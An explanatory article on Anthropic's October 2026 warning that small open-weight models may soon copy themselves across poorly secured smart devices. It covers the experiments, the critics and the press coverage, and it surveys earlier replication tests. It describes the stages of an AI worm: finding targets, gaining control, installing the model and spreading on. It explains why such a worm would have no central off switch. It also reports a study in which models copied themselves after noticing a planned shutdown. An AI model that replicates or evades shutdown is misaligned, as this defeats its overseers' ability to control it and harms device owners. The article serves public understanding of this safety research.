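# Anthropic's October 2026 warning that small AI models may soon copy themselves across smart devices

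## What Anthropic published on 12 October 2026

AI self-replication is when an AI system copies itself onto another computer and keeps working there without human help. Safety researchers have long treated it as a point at which people could lose control of a system, because nobody can reliably find and shut off every copy once copies run in places their makers do not know about. Nolan noted in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) that most of the recent worry had been about frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, which have to run in data centers.

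On 12 October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude chatbot, argued that much smaller models could pose the same kind of danger. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman (2026) reported experiments that suggested to them that small models "may be months away" from copying themselves across cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. Both work on the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities and security problems in AI models.

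Zhou and Freeman found that small models can already do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full sequence in tests that Zhou and Freeman call simplified. They forecast that small models will be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect a self-copying program built on such a model to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, and to be hard to shut down. Unlike ordinary malicious software, it could also work out how to use a device it had not encountered before.

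Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level of capability by the end of the year. They write that working replicators "may be possible soon after", but give no date. Some of the press misread this and moved replication forward to the end of the year. The Reuters story that KSL ran as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) said small models would be able to replicate by then, and Jon Haworth's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), for ABC News, said they might. The ABC News story also left out that GLM-5.2 got its result in simplified tests, which the Reuters story mentioned. The post's title probably added to the confusion, since "may be capable" is in the present tense while the first sentence puts small models some months short.

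### Models, weights and the missing off switch

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its parameters, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned. The developer adjusts these numbers by training the model on large amounts of writing. The file that holds them is called the model's weights, and anyone who has it can run the model.

The file can be an ordinary size. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes installing a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on the cheap single-board computer that controls part of his house. The weights took up 768 megabytes, less than many films. They had been quantized, which means that each number was stored in fewer bits. This shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Zhou and Freeman call a model "small" if it has at most 30 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 has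 hundreds of billions, and according to Nolan some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion.

Running a trained model to get output is called inference. Engineers measure its speed in tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. When Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

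A model that only produces text cannot act on another machine by itself. It needs a harness, the software that carries out the commands it writes and passes back the results. Saxton used a harmless one. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model kept the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. In a replication test, the harness lets the model run commands on a computer in the same way, and interpreting the results depends heavily on how much of the work is done by the harness and how much by the model.

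Who can stop a model depends on who holds its weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself. Users send text to machines running the model and get text back, so if something goes wrong, Anthropic can close an account or take the model down. Google and Z.ai have published the weights of Gemma and GLM-5.2, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own hardware. If Google deleted the download page, every existing copy would keep working, and Google would not know where most of them were.

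This is what Zhou and Freeman mean when they write that "there's no centralized point to shut off". An owner who notices that their TV box has been hijacked can unplug it and stop that copy, but no person or company can do that for all of the boxes at once.

### Worms, botnets and household devices

An internet-of-things (IoT) device is an everyday object with a network connection, such as a camera, oven or vacuum cleaner. The main example here is the TV box, a small computer that plugs into a television to stream video. Zhou and Freeman bought theirs for about $55 each. They expect homes and small businesses to be early targets because their devices are online and "historically, have had minimal security measures in place" (quoted in Wright, *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*, 2026). They add that more and more of these devices now come with small chips for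 running AI models, which would make them more useful to an intruder.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human input. For example, a worm might get into a home security camera whose owner never changed the factory password, then use that camera to look for others with the same weakness. A worm can create a botnet, which is a large group of hijacked devices under common control. The best-known example is Mirai, which in 2016 took over cameras and home routers, most of them without their owners' knowledge, and made them all send traffic to a chosen website at once until the site could no longer serve its real visitors.

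Mirai had no AI and followed a fixed script, so it could enter only the kinds of device it was written to enter. In an AI worm, a language model makes the decisions, so in principle the worm can examine an unfamiliar machine and try something suited to it. The technology site Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), gave this as the reason such worms could be a much greater threat than Mirai was.

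The warning depends on where an AI worm runs its model. If the worm sent its questions to a model in a company's data center, the company could cut it off, leaving it unable to make decisions. Zhou and Freeman are concerned with a worm that runs the model on the machines it has taken over. It would carry the weights with it, or download them afresh from a public site, so that "the weights would become part of the malware payload". Such a program, called a replicator, needs no outside service to run its model, though one that downloads the weights would still need a site to serve the file. A replicator is also much larger than Mirai, whose program was tiny. Even a compressed small model takes up gigabytes, and every new host must have enough memory to hold its share.

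### Replication in four stages

Zhou and Freeman classify their work as research on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a term safety researchers had used for some years. They define it as a model "deploying and propagating itself without human control". "Adaptation" means that the model adjusts to new conditions as it spreads, such as an unfamiliar type of device or a network that has changed since the last attempt.

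For RepliBench, a set of tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided this ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. This list fits a frontier model escaping from its developer, which would have to steal its own weights and then buy or otherwise obtain a lot of computing power. A replicator built on an open-weight model avoids much of what should make that escape hard, because its weights are already public and it takes computing power from the devices it breaks into.

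What remains, in the case Zhou and Freeman consider, is a cycle of four stages:

- Find a target: locate another device on the network that might be open to attack.
- Gain control of it, so that the program can run commands there.
- Get a model running on it. This is the set-up step, and it can be awkward, because the new machine may have an unfamiliar processor, little memory and none of the usual software.
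- Continue from there, with the new copy looking for targets of its own.

End-to-end replication means completing all four stages. The last stage distinguishes a worm from a break-in, because a program that reaches a second machine and stops there has spread only once.

The post's phrase "many of the individual steps" is a much weaker claim than it may sound, because a model can be fairly good at each stage and still poor at completing the whole cycle. If, for illustration, a model succeeds at each of the four stages 80 percent of the time, it gets through all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴) and makes three successive copies without a failure about 7 percent of the time. Retries improve these odds, and a worm may have many of them, since a failed attempt on one TV box does not stop it from trying the next.

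The evidence is also uneven across the stages. Zhou and Freeman report that in the set-up step, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. To test the whole cycle, they planted a worm in an isolated network of eight machines, and GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. They made gaining control easy by not requiring passwords on the machines, so they call the results an upper bound on real-world success.

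### What Zhou and Freeman did not claim

Everything in the post comes from experiments the researchers set up themselves or from projecting the results forward. They did not report finding a replicator in the wild.

The researchers did not build a complete rogue replicator on household devices either. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", they write, in a line that Saxton quotes. The 15 TV boxes were real, but the researchers networked them themselves to test whether a model could run on them at all, and nothing spread from box to box. Spreading did occur in the eight-machine test, but the machines were cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices.

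The two experiments also used models of very different sizes. The TV boxes ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle, and it is far too big for those boxes. Fifteen boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each have 60 gigabytes in total, whereas even a 200-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter, needs about 100. As of October 2026, no single model had both fitted on the cheap hardware and completed the cycle, so the post relies on its forecast to connect the two results.

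### Where readers parted

Objections came within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed and had still failed to demonstrate the headline. Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's rewards program for reporting security flaws, called the post marketing driven by fear. Their objections, like most of the argument since, were less about the numbers than about what can be concluded from them.

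Readers disagree partly about hardware. Fifteen devices that researchers have deliberately connected are easier to use together than fifteen devices in separate homes. It is unclear whether a small model could coordinate devices across homes by itself, or do anything useful at that speed. Readers also disagree about whether GLM-5.2's run counts as replication when someone else had set up the access it needed, and whether a trend in small models' general ability can predict when they will gain this particular skill.

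Others accept that models could do this but ask what it would change. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat less novel than it seems. Mirai is the obvious reason to think so. It hijacked a great many cameras with a fixed script, and an intruder who can already do that may gain little from using a language model. The counterargument is that a model could get into devices that no script was written for.

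Zhou and Freeman advise people to harden their systems against self-copying models but also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay". Whether this advice is sensible or fatalistic depends on how fast a program whose copies double every few days would really spread, whether device makers, network operators and the sites that host model weights could together hold it back, and whether AI developers' own safety rules apply to small models that anyone can download.

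## The case that self-copying AI on household devices is near

Zhou and Freeman build on other researchers' work, in which AI agents behaved as worms on a cluster of GPUs, the expensive chips that data centers use to run AI. The agents scanned their network, broke into another machine and copied a model's weights onto it. Zhou and Freeman write that GPUs would be an obvious target for such a program, but that "expensive accelerators aren't strictly necessary". They argue that cheap devices would do, and that small models will soon be capable enough to spread across them.

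They do not number their premises, but the argument has six steps:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A small model can run on cheap household devices if several of them share the work. | Measured, on TV boxes that the researchers had networked |
| Small models can get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. | Measured |
| An open-weight model can complete the whole copying cycle. | Measured in a simplified network, with GLM-5.2, which is not a small model |
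| Small models will be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. | Extrapolated from past improvement |
| A small model with GLM-5.2's general ability will also be able to complete the cycle. | Assumed |
| Homes and small businesses have enough poorly protected devices for a replicator to live on. | Assumed, from the history of such devices |

If all six hold, replicators built on small models may be possible soon after the end of 2026. This conclusion does not depend on a model deciding to escape, because a person could release a replicator on purpose, as people did with Mirai.

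### Small enough and capable enough

A replicator's model has to be small enough to fit on the devices it infects and capable enough to recover without help when something goes wrong. Until now these requirements have conflicted, because the models that could complete the cycle were large.

A self-copying program with a larger model has to take over more devices and keep them connected. At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. A TV box has 4 gigabytes of memory and needs some of that for its own software, so the model would have to be spread over at least four boxes, and in practice more. A model with 200 billion parameters would need at least 25 boxes.

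Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close mainly because small models keep getting more capable without getting larger, but the AI chips in newer household devices should help too.

Small models still lack reliability over a whole sequence of steps, but a modest improvement at each step can make a large difference. In the earlier illustration, raising the success rate at each stage from 80 to 95 percent raises the chance of three successive copies without a failure from about 7 percent to 54 percent. A model could therefore seem unable to replicate until shortly before it became fairly good at it.

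Zhou and Freeman draw a comparison with coding agents in early 2024. A coding agent is a language model with a harness that lets it write, run and correct software. At that time, they could often write short pieces of working code but usually failed at jobs with many steps. Two years later, many professional programmers used them every day.

Coding and replication need many of the same skills, such as running commands, interpreting error messages and trying something else when an attempt fails. Developers who train small models to program better are probably making them better at replication too, whether or not they intend to. This is one reason to expect that a small model with GLM-5.2's general ability could also do what GLM-5.2 did in the copying test. Another is that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the cycle, while small models managed only parts of it.

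The date comes from the extrapolation, which Zhou and Freeman call a rough estimate, according to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), The Dispute Index's summary of the controversy.

Nolan describes a program that could in theory spread across millions of poorly secured devices. To argue that there are enough targets, the researchers rely on the poor security record of household devices. They did not use their TV boxes to find out how many such boxes an intruder could get into.

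### What would set it apart from ordinary malware

Botnets made of household devices have existed for years. The main argument that self-copying AI would be worse is that it could figure out unfamiliar devices.

During set-up on a machine with an unusual processor, a language model can check what kind of machine it is on, try to install suitable software, read the error message if that fails, and try another way. The 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on nearly every type of hardware in the tests.

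That result concerns installing a model on a machine the program already controls. Breaking into an unfamiliar device is a different task, which Zhou and Freeman made trivial in their copying test. Other work provides some evidence that AI can do it. Wright reports that earlier in 2026, academics built a worm around an open-source language model. It spread through a network of Linux, Windows and IoT machines by exploiting common weaknesses such as reused passwords.

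A replicator could also pass on what it had learned. A model's weights do not change while it runs, so a new copy would normally have no information about earlier attempts. Zhou and Freeman had small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the models succeeded at the set-up task 45 percent of the time in the first generation and as much as 84 percent in later ones. That reduces the average number of attempts needed for each success from about 2.2 to as few as 1.2.

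This means a replicator could improve after its release without further work by its maker. But the improvement was measured only in the set-up step. It is an assumption that notes would help as much with finding and entering new devices, or that copies in different homes could share them.

The last difference is that a replicator could survive the closing of any one account or server. The operator of an ordinary botnet often controls it from a central server. If police seize that server, the devices stay infected but stop receiving orders. A replicator that runs its own model could carry on without orders.

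Zhou and Freeman infer this from how a replicator would be built and have not observed it. The Dispute Index notes that in their copying test, the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. Shutting down that server would have ended the experiment.

### The "digital slime mold"

Zhou and Freeman call this kind of AI a "digital slime mold". Slime molds are simple organisms that creep over damp wood and dead leaves in search of food. The best-studied species is a single giant cell with no brain that typically moves about a centimeter an hour. If someone cuts it into pieces, each piece can survive on its own.

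The name is meant to suggest something slow and decentralized. A replicator would be slow because it has to move gigabytes of weights to each new group of devices and then run on very weak hardware. Its numbers are expected to double over days, while those of Slammer, a tiny worm that spread across the internet in 2003, initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

Press coverage made the image more dramatic. Wright describes a virus spreading like a slime mold "colonizing a petri dish" and hijacked consumer devices becoming "a giant, distributed battery". Zhou and Freeman worry less about a sudden takeover than about a program that nobody can get rid of. Slowness gives people more time to respond, but they would still have to clean or disconnect the infected devices, most of which belong to people who do not know that anything is wrong.

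### The advice and its reception

Zhou and Freeman's advice to harden systems follows from the rest of the argument, because device security is the factor that people can most easily change. Nobody can recall the open-weight models that are already public, and many companies in several countries are working to improve small models. But manufacturers can sell better-protected devices, and owners can replace the least secure of their old ones.

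Their other advice, to prepare for replicators that are here to stay, assumes that this will not be enough. Mirai again gives some reason to think so. Its creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but its code was already public, and other people have kept making new versions. Wright takes the recommendation to mean that Anthropic regards self-replicating AI as inevitable, but the advice doesn't require that, since it can make sense to prepare for something that is merely likely enough and bad enough.

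Some outside commentators thought the warning worth taking seriously. The Dispute Index paraphrased Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, as calling the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model can suddenly do something that weaker models could not. Someone could accept Mollick's reason for monitoring small models without accepting the forecast for the end of 2026. Wright called the tests "pretty lax" on security but thought they still put "a sharper edge" on the old fear that AI systems could escape human control and hijack consumer devices.

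## The case that the warning goes beyond its evidence

Gregory Kurtzer made the most specific early objection. He pointed out on X that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open, with no password or login needed. The Dispute Index summarizes his objection as a complaint that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Nolan quotes Kurtzer's demand that Anthropic "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities".

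The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Vigliarolo's article accused Anthropic of conjuring up another threat that does not exist yet. Marco Figueroa also attacked the company's motives. In a post that Wright quotes, he called for rigorous science and dismissed Anthropic's work as "fear mongering driven marketing dressed up as a breakthrough".

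Critics make four objections that people often conflate: the tests were too easy, the researchers never combined the parts, the danger is not new, and Anthropic benefits from alarm. Each objection would take different evidence to settle, and two of them are in tension.

### The tests were too easy

Zhou and Freeman call their copying result an upper bound, meaning that success against real devices should be no higher. Critics can point out that an upper bound of four trials in five is consistent with any lower rate, including zero if the program can't break into real devices. If none of the test machines has defenses against intrusion, the test measures what the program does once it is inside, but not how often it would get in.

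The models had help beyond the missing login. Wright describes another experiment with two networks of eight machines each and a gateway machine between them that was harder to get past. The researchers handled both the break-ins and the inference setup, so the models mostly had to navigate the networks.

Critics can fairly ask how many household devices are as open as the test machines were, because the experiments did not measure that. The design can be defended, since researchers often make one stage trivial so that they can study the others. If a model had failed at the first password, the experiments would not have shown whether it could install software on the machine behind it. Unlocked devices are also realistic, given how many cameras Mirai entered with factory passwords.

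A laboratory could measure how often GLM-5.2 breaks into devices by buying a few dozen popular ones, leaving them in their factory state on an isolated network, and running the same copying test without arranging any access. If the model got into none of them, Kurtzer would be right about the hacking part of his complaint. But getting into even one in ten might be enough for a worm, because it can keep trying new targets.

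His complaint about agency is weaker, because a criminal who released a self-copying model would tell it to spread, just as the researchers did. That instruction meant the experiments tested only whether a model could spread. Researchers would have to leave it out to learn whether a model would spread on its own. The experiments therefore don't support the fear that a model will decide to escape, which phrases like "rogue AI" encourage.

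### The researchers never joined the parts

Kurtzer could still say that the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline" even if all the machines had had strong passwords and GLM-5.2 had gotten past every one. The headline is about models that need no data center, but GLM-5.2 is far too large for household devices and ran on a separate server during the test.

It did not copy itself, either. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), reports that the model it installed on each machine was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model from Meta. Under a strict definition of self-replication, the copy has to be the same kind of thing as the original, so that result does not count. A looser definition would treat the worm as the whole package of instructions, software and model, in which case something did spread from machine to machine, though not the model that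 made the decisions.

Kurtzer's point about the testing software also supports this case, because a copy has not completed the last stage of the cycle by itself if outside software has to start the new program.

Joining the parts could also cause problems that neither experiment would reveal. The model on the TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a command that took 200 tokens to work out and write would need about eight and a half minutes, and a set-up job with 50 such commands would take about seven hours. Each box held a different piece of the model, so the whole group might stop working if one owner switched off a box during that time. GLM-5.2 ran on a server and had neither problem.

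Zhou and Freeman had an obvious reason not to build a complete replicator, because it would have been what they were warning about and they would have had to keep it from getting out. That may excuse the missing demonstration, but the warning still lacks one, and Kurtzer objects to the headline.

A demonstration in a sealed laboratory would answer him if a small model running on one group of TV boxes took over a second group and started a copy of itself there, and that copy then took over a third.

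### The danger is not new

In an Engadget feature published on 31 October, after the first round of arguments, Bonifacic objected that the threat is "less novel than it seems". He could be right even if every experiment was sound.

The record of ordinary botnets supports him. QbitAI mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that at its peak controlled more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes and cheap routers. Its operators took over the same sort of hardware that Zhou and Freeman bought, without needing a language model. If criminals can already do that, owners and manufacturers have enough reason to secure these devices, whatever small models turn out to be able to do.

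The objection that the danger is not new is hard to square with the objection that the tests were too easy. The first rests on the fact that simple programs have been getting into real devices by the million, and the second on the claim that real devices are harder to get into than the laboratory machines. A critic can hold a moderate version of both, in which plenty of devices are open to a script and a language model adds little to it. But then the lack of a login on the test machines matters much less, because an unlocked machine is a fair stand-in for many of the devices in people's homes.

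Researchers could test what a language model adds to a worm by releasing a scripted worm and an AI worm on identical isolated networks, each with the same mixture of devices, including some that neither worm's maker had prepared for. Any device that only the AI worm could enter would be evidence against Bonifacic's argument. If both worms entered the same devices, he would have a strong case, at least on access. The comparison would also have to account for the difficulty of moving the model's weights.

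### Anthropic gains from alarm

Serazio (2026) described warnings about AI as marketing before Figueroa did. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, published three days before the post, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is.

Editors at the news site TechCrunch had discussed the same idea in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kirsten Korosec suggested that AI companies may be showing off, perhaps unintentionally, when they keep describing how their models break out of restrictions, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. She also thought investors might value a company more highly because its products sounded dangerous, as Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

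In November some famous people backed the accusation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Future of Life Institute publicized it on 18 November in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The statement is about the race to build AI that improves itself and does not mention household devices.

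Its signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI development to go as fast as possible, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Verdon and Soares almost certainly disagree about how dangerous AI is, so their agreement about Anthropic's branding is weak evidence for or against any particular warning.

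The idea that Anthropic was showing off its own technology does not fit the case of the TV boxes very well. The models that produced the main results came from other companies, including Google and Z.ai.

A different commercial motive fits better. Anthropic sells access to models it keeps on its own servers, while several competitors give their weights away. A warning that nobody can switch off a downloadable model favors Anthropic's business model. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", but does not mention open weights. However, the advice Wright quotes from the post is to harden devices against replicators, which would not disadvantage Anthropic's competitors.

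Others in the debate, like Anthropic, have commercial interests. Malwarebytes, which makes antivirus software, passed the warning on to its customers in Arntz's *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). On the other side, Thomas Wolf, who signed the November statement, co-founded Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading open-weight models.

People at Anthropic answer that they mean what they say. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and added that the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Newport quotes these remarks to condemn them in *Anthropic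 Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The remarks are still decent evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would not volunteer that it lacks a plan.

Anthropic had been giving warnings like this for some time. In May 2026, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* described the company's identity as "wrapped around warning the world about AI risk". Anthropic had just told Axios that it was seeing early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and its researchers thought the world should know.

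Some TechCrunch editors also doubted that the alarm was a sales technique. According to Ifeng, Sean O'Kane thought that recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, looked more like companies failing to control their products than like publicity. Korosec conceded that many of the people giving the warnings were probably worried. Anthony Ha complained that "more than 10 percent" was a subjective number, backed by no calculation that anyone could check.

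Ha's complaint applies less to the household-device warning, because outsiders can check it fairly easily. They can download GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 and buy the same TV boxes, so a university laboratory with no shares to sell could repeat the experiments. Critics can also check the company's forecast for the end of 2026 once that date passes. If outsiders got much worse results than Anthropic did, or if its dated warnings regularly proved premature, Figueroa's description would start to look accurate. Hubinger's sincerity would then be a weak defense, because sincere people can also exaggerate.

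Frequent warnings have already made some readers impatient. One of the first comments on Slashdot's post about the story was "another day, another AI company 'warning'", followed by a remark about pumping the bubble. The Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (クラウド Watch) put the charge of fear-mongering in the headline of *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) and described it as a doubt that comes up with every warning. Bordoloi (2026) asked in the headline of *Anthropic's Self-Replicating AI Warning* whether the threat was real or "another instance" of fear-mongering.

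### How the press carried the story

Zhou and Freeman's opening sentence is about small models being "months away from being capable enough to self-replicate". Most headlines attributed the warning to Anthropic and kept a "could" or a "may". Writers were less careful to distinguish the ability to spread from actual spread. In *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote for The Next Web that small models may be "months from spreading", which turns a forecast about ability into a forecast of an outbreak.

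*AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026), from Scripps News, leaves the word "small" out of its headline, so a reader could take it to mean any AI system, though the summary includes the word. At least one article in the security press did better. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026), from SecurityWeek, separates what the experiments showed, that cheap TV boxes can run capable models, from what might follow.

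Many newspapers ran the Reuters story, and small changes in wording mattered. The Deccan Chronicle's version said small models "could complete the many steps needed for replication", then added that they struggled with the process as a whole. Zhou and Freeman had made a weaker claim, that such models can complete "many of the individual steps". The Express Tribune combined both points in its subheading, which said small models "could replicate, but struggled to complete the entire process". That contradicts itself, because replicating requires completing the process.

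Outlets also differed in how much they told readers about the limits of the tests:

| Coverage | What readers learned about the limits |
|---|---|
| Reuters, in the Deccan Chronicle | The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed |
| ABC News | Nothing about the simplifications |
| Nolan, for Fortune | The network was simulated; the missing login appears as Kurtzer's objection |
| Wright, for Gizmodo | The break-in was trivial, the result was an upper bound, and no full replicator exists |
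| Ars Technica, as quoted on Slashdot | The experiment had revealed "significant challenges", which tempered the finding |
| QbitAI | The devices were emulated and needed no login, with no comment on what this meant for the result |

Wright's article had the most colorful headline of the group, about a slime mold feeding on smart devices, but it also gave the fullest account of the shortcuts. Nolan gave the critics a good deal of space, but readers might have thought that Kurtzer had exposed the missing login, when the researchers had disclosed it themselves.

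Saxton, writing about his own home computer, mentioned the missing login, the upper bound and the absence of a complete replicator in his first paragraph, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Ars Technica was more accurate than most about the date. In the passage on Slashdot, it wrote that small models may be able to replicate "by next year", which is close to what Zhou and Freeman wrote. But in the same sentence it wrote that they may do so on "all kinds" of IoT devices. The researchers had tested nine types of hardware, and only for the set-up step.

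English-language reports generally led with small models and household gadgets and mentioned GLM-5.2 further down, where Nolan and Wright both identified its developer as Chinese. QbitAI opened with GLM-5.2, exclaiming that the model could already make AI "reproduce", and later praised its "astonishing stability" in the copying test. It never mentioned that the model was Chinese, which its readers presumably knew. Leading with GLM-5.2 was defensible, since its run was the closest thing to replication in the post.

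QbitAI's headline was less defensible. It said tests had shown AI copying itself into smart home appliances fully autonomously, but the only machines infected were cloud computers imitating Android devices. The article itself acknowledged that people had divided the model among the TV boxes by hand. It also said a network of hijacked boxes would have no central server, without mentioning that GLM-5.2 had needed a separate server in the test. Like Reuters and ABC News, QbitAI moved the possible arrival of small replicators forward to the end of the year.

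Another Chinese outlet, Xinzhiyuan, went further, with a headline about small models already showing signs of life and AI worms setting off a global IoT disaster. The first claim may have come from a literal translation. QbitAI quotes Zhou and Freeman as comparing AI worms with the coding agents of 2024 and seeing "signs of life" in them. In English, researchers use that phrase for a project that has begun to work a little, but a word-for-word translation applied to the models themselves suggests that they are alive.

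## What earlier tests of AI self-replication had shown

Researchers had been testing whether language models can copy themselves for almost three years before Anthropic published its post. The first models failed at nearly everything, but by May 2026 one small model had produced a chain of working copies on machines in four countries. The tests differed widely, and in every one the researchers did part of the work for the model. Which part they did largely determines how much a success rate means.

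### The first tests, in 2023

The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how close the models of the time were to surviving and copying themselves without human help. It defines this ability as the extent to which a model can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

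The definition does not require a model to be able to steal its weights from its developer, so that the threshold would still be useful after a leak. It therefore also covers open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

The team built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up university login details. In another task, which closely resembled what this debate calls the set-up step, the agent had to install GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a rented server and get it to produce text.

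Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so a model that failed them was probably far from being able to replicate. A model might also pass them and still be unable to replicate.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on simple tasks such as finding the password or looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. None got GPT-J running. In the best attempt, an agent rented a large machine and downloaded some relevant code onto it, but got no further.

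The agents often made a plausible plan and carried out several steps, then got stuck repeating a command that did not work or made up a result. One agent, told to ensure that its own program would always restart after a crash, tried to test its solution with a command that would have shut it down if the program had really been on that machine. Zhou and Freeman describe the small models of 2026 similarly, although the steps are now much harder.

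Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned against expecting this to last, because someone could build a better harness, train the same models further, or use larger ones. They had a little evidence that further training could help. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier, less-trained version, although OpenAI had meant the extra training to make the model more helpful and less harmful rather than better at replicating.

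### Copying onto a machine that is already open

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported much more success in their paper *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 models, mostly ones with open weights, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on its developer's server. They told each model to replicate itself but not how. To succeed, a model had to produce a separate running copy that had the same functions and would keep working if the original stopped.

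Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and a success rate of 10 percent, while one with 123 billion parameters had a rate of 70 percent.

Each model had only ten trials, so these numbers are rough. The 14-billion-parameter result rests on a single success. A model that replicates in a quarter of its attempts would fail all ten trials about 6 percent of the time, so a few of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been able to replicate.

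The main dispute was whether this should count as replication. Pan and colleagues define replication as copying to a device that the AI system already "has access to", so the test did not involve breaking into one. The device was also a container, a closed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine.

Critics had already objected to an earlier paper by the same team, in which two models with about 70 billion parameters replicated in 50 and 90 percent of trials. A critique titled *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* pointed out gaps in that paper's statistics and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, a much smaller move than reaching another computer. It answered "Yes and no" to whether people should be concerned. It also suggested controlled experiments on models of varying ability, and the 32-model study was a step in that direction.

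The Fudan experiments met the strict definition of self-replication, which Anthropic's copying test did not. But they did not include finding another machine and getting into it, the steps that would make a self-copying program a worm.

They also found that no model scoring below 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, managed to replicate. This gives some support to the assumption behind Zhou and Freeman's forecast that replication comes with general ability. Some models coped with target machines that lacked software, had restricted network access or had too little disk space, and household devices would present all of these problems.

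The team also reported cases in which a model working on something else noticed that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. Zhou and Freeman's experiments did not test for this.

### RepliBench and its finding of no credible threat

At about the same time, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute came to a more reassuring conclusion after testing five frontier models on *RepliBench*. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering the four parts of replication described earlier.

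The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and take model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would run reliably. Black and colleagues found that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but were improving quickly.

The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. This scoring is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7 percent of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. It is a reasonable measure for a worm that can keep trying new targets, but much less informative about a model that has to get ten things right in a row.

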